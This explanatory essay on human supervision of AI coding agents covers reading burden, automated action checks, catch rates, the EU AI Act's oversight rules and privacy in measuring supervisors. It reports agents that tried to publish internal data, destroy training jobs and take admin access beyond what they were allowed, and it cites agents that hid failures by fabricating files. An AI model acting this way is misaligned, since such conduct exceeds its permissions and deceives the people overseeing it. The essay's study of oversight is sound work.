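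The sheer volume of work is another argument against routine approval. Wilmers and colleagues found that, by August 2026, the hours worked by interactive agents at Anthropic outnumbered employees' hours by six to one, and that human attention had become the bottleneck for what agents produce. Hochstein lists the study's estimates of how long one person would need to read a week's output from their own agents, at 250 words a minute:

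| Department | Hours of reading | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer would need more than two and a half weeks without sleep to read one week's output. This is only a rough guide to the work of supervision, because much of the output presumably needs no reading and checking a passage takes longer than reading it. But engineers could not review everything even if they were more conscientious.

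Reducing the time agents spend waiting for people is not always worthwhile. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a person. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that waits an hour for an answer may cost a firm much less than one that spends the hour on the wrong task. Anthropic also sells the agents, so it has a commercial interest in letting them run for longer.

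### What people would still supervise

Anthropic gives three examples of actions that the automated check stopped inside the company, each of which was dangerous in itself. One agent tried to publish an internal report on a public website after an upload failed. Another was about to destroy training jobs running on hundreds of processors. A third, asked to set up read-only access to billing, tried to use a role with full administrative control.

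Software that looks for destructive actions would have had no reason to block the agent in the first fly task, which read the data and wrote the file it was supposed to. The same is true of code that ignores refunds. People therefore still have to judge whether the agent understood the request, used a sound method and got the right result. They also have to decide what the automated check should block, and Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

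Supervisors' vigilance still needs measuring after a firm stops asking them to approve routine commands. An evaluator then has little reason to plant dangerous commands, and planted errors would be more useful in the plans, analyses and finished code that supervisors still review. If the firm kept measuring only command approvals, it could conclude that it had solved the problem even if its staff were catching fewer faulty analyses every month.

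Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if its automated check blocks an agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session. The user must then decide on requests from an agent that has repeatedly attempted actions the software classed as risky, and may have had little recent practice at doing so. This is close to the situation Bainbridge described in industrial control rooms. But a rare prompt might get more attention than the hundredth prompt of the day. This case deserves its own test, and an evaluator could run one by planting a dangerous request just after the switch to see whether the user catches it.

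Hochstein describes Anthropic staff who use agents to supervise other agents, by having one sort the others' requests or review another's output. This coordination, called "meta-work" in the study, takes up the most time in the infrastructure group, at 29%. If the sorting agent passes on 90% of the requests that matter and the supervisor catches 60% of the problems in those, the combined catch rate is 54%. An evaluator who tested only the supervisor would report 60%. Improving the supervisor would not help with the 10% of important requests that the sorting agent fails to pass on.

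### Whether alignment will end supervision

Supervision is worthwhile only because agents make mistakes. As an agent's error rate falls, fewer checks are worth the time they take. On this view, developers should spend their money on better-aligned agents, and declining vigilance is a temporary problem.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now. The second point is weak evidence that oversight is useful, because a law can require something that no longer helps. They also argue that flexibility brings failures, because an agent that serves many users will meet people who want incompatible things. If finance wants refunds subtracted from a sales total and marketing wants them left in, no single figure will satisfy both, however well aligned the agent is, so somebody has to choose. But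 choosing between legitimate aims is a different job from spotting errors, so this argument supports keeping people involved more than keeping them vigilant.

A milder version of the view is that training on people's preferences will protect oversight, since people can give low ratings to outputs that undermine it. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people often prefer fluent, agreeable and confident outputs, including ones that make them less sceptical. They add that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which makes human ratings even less able to correct the problem.

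A firm that wants to stop checking an agent's payments also needs evidence that the error rate is very low. Under the assumptions used earlier, that takes about 1,500 checks in a row without finding an error. A clean record means very little if the person doing the checks has stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures, for instance by fabricating files, so a lack of reported problems is not enough either. Automated tests can supply much of the evidence where a correct answer is known. For other work, the case for ending supervision depends on checks by people who were paying close attention.

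### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act already divides responsibility between developers and employers, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications. An agent that repairs web pages would normally fall outside this class.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

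For most high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, is an exception, and two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a firm could replace routine approval with an automated check, as long as people could still notice problems and intervene.

Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement. When Skitka explained the bias to students beforehand, they followed fewer wrong instructions from the aid but missed just as many events that it failed to announce. A developer might argue that a clear warning meets the awareness requirement, but the broader duty to make oversight effective should require more.

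These rules do not apply yet, because amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the AI Act's third annex, which include recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained more time.

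Delays in writing technical standards were one reason for the postponement. A system that conforms to the EU's harmonised standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one of these standards, on quality management for AI providers, and were still developing the rest. So no harmonised standard yet covers human oversight or tells a developer what evidence would show that the oversight works.

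The requirements of the eventual standard will matter a great deal, because many developers will probably meet them and do little more. The standard could require a trial with planted errors, or only the kind of checklist that Langer, Lazar and Baum describe.

### Measuring attention without spying on staff

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to monitor supervisors and acknowledge that these are a form of workplace surveillance. An employer might collect the data to improve oversight and later use it to judge staff. A record of every planted error a supervisor missed would be an unusually detailed file of that person's failures, and the employer would have deliberately caused each one.

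Using such records in appraisals would also be unfair, because a few planted errors are weak evidence about one person. A supervisor who catches 80% of errors on average will still catch three or fewer out of five about a quarter of the time. It would distort the measure too, because supervisors who feared for their jobs could protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful, which would raise the catch rate and waste much sound work.

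An agent can be scored without judging individual supervisors. The score compares groups, so the employer needs to see only each group's average. The statistical analysis needs individual results, but an outside evaluator could hold these and delete them afterwards. Groups must be large enough to hide each member's result. In a team of three, two people who tell each other their results can work out the third's from the average.

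Consent is harder to get, because an employee may not feel free to refuse a manager's request. An evaluator could recruit through someone outside the management line, let people withdraw without giving a reason, and keep the employer from learning who refused. Using paid testers from outside the firm avoids the problem almost entirely. But they have less at stake than employees, so their catch rates may be less representative of those at work.

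The agreement should ban the use of individual scores in appraisals before the trial begins, since a manager who already has the scores will find it hard to forget them. This ban conflicts with the suggestion by Mitchell and colleagues that a missed planted error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining, which requires somebody to know who missed it. The software could notify only the supervisor when a break is needed, and retraining could be offered to the whole group.

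Airports do act on individual results, because EU rules require extra training for screeners who catch too few projected threats. This is easier to defend for screeners, since finding threats is their main job and each of them sees hundreds of the images. It is harder to defend for a programmer who reviews an agent's work between meetings and sees five planted errors in a fortnight.

The law also restricts some ways of measuring attention. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and classifies AI tools for managing workers as high-risk. Software that inferred boredom from a supervisor's face could fall under the ban, whereas counting planted errors involves no emotion recognition. An AI system that scored supervisors' attention to assign their work could be high-risk and need human oversight. Employers would probably lose little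 by avoiding biometric methods, since the physical measurements in *Looks Fine to Me* were poor indicators of who had caught a defect.
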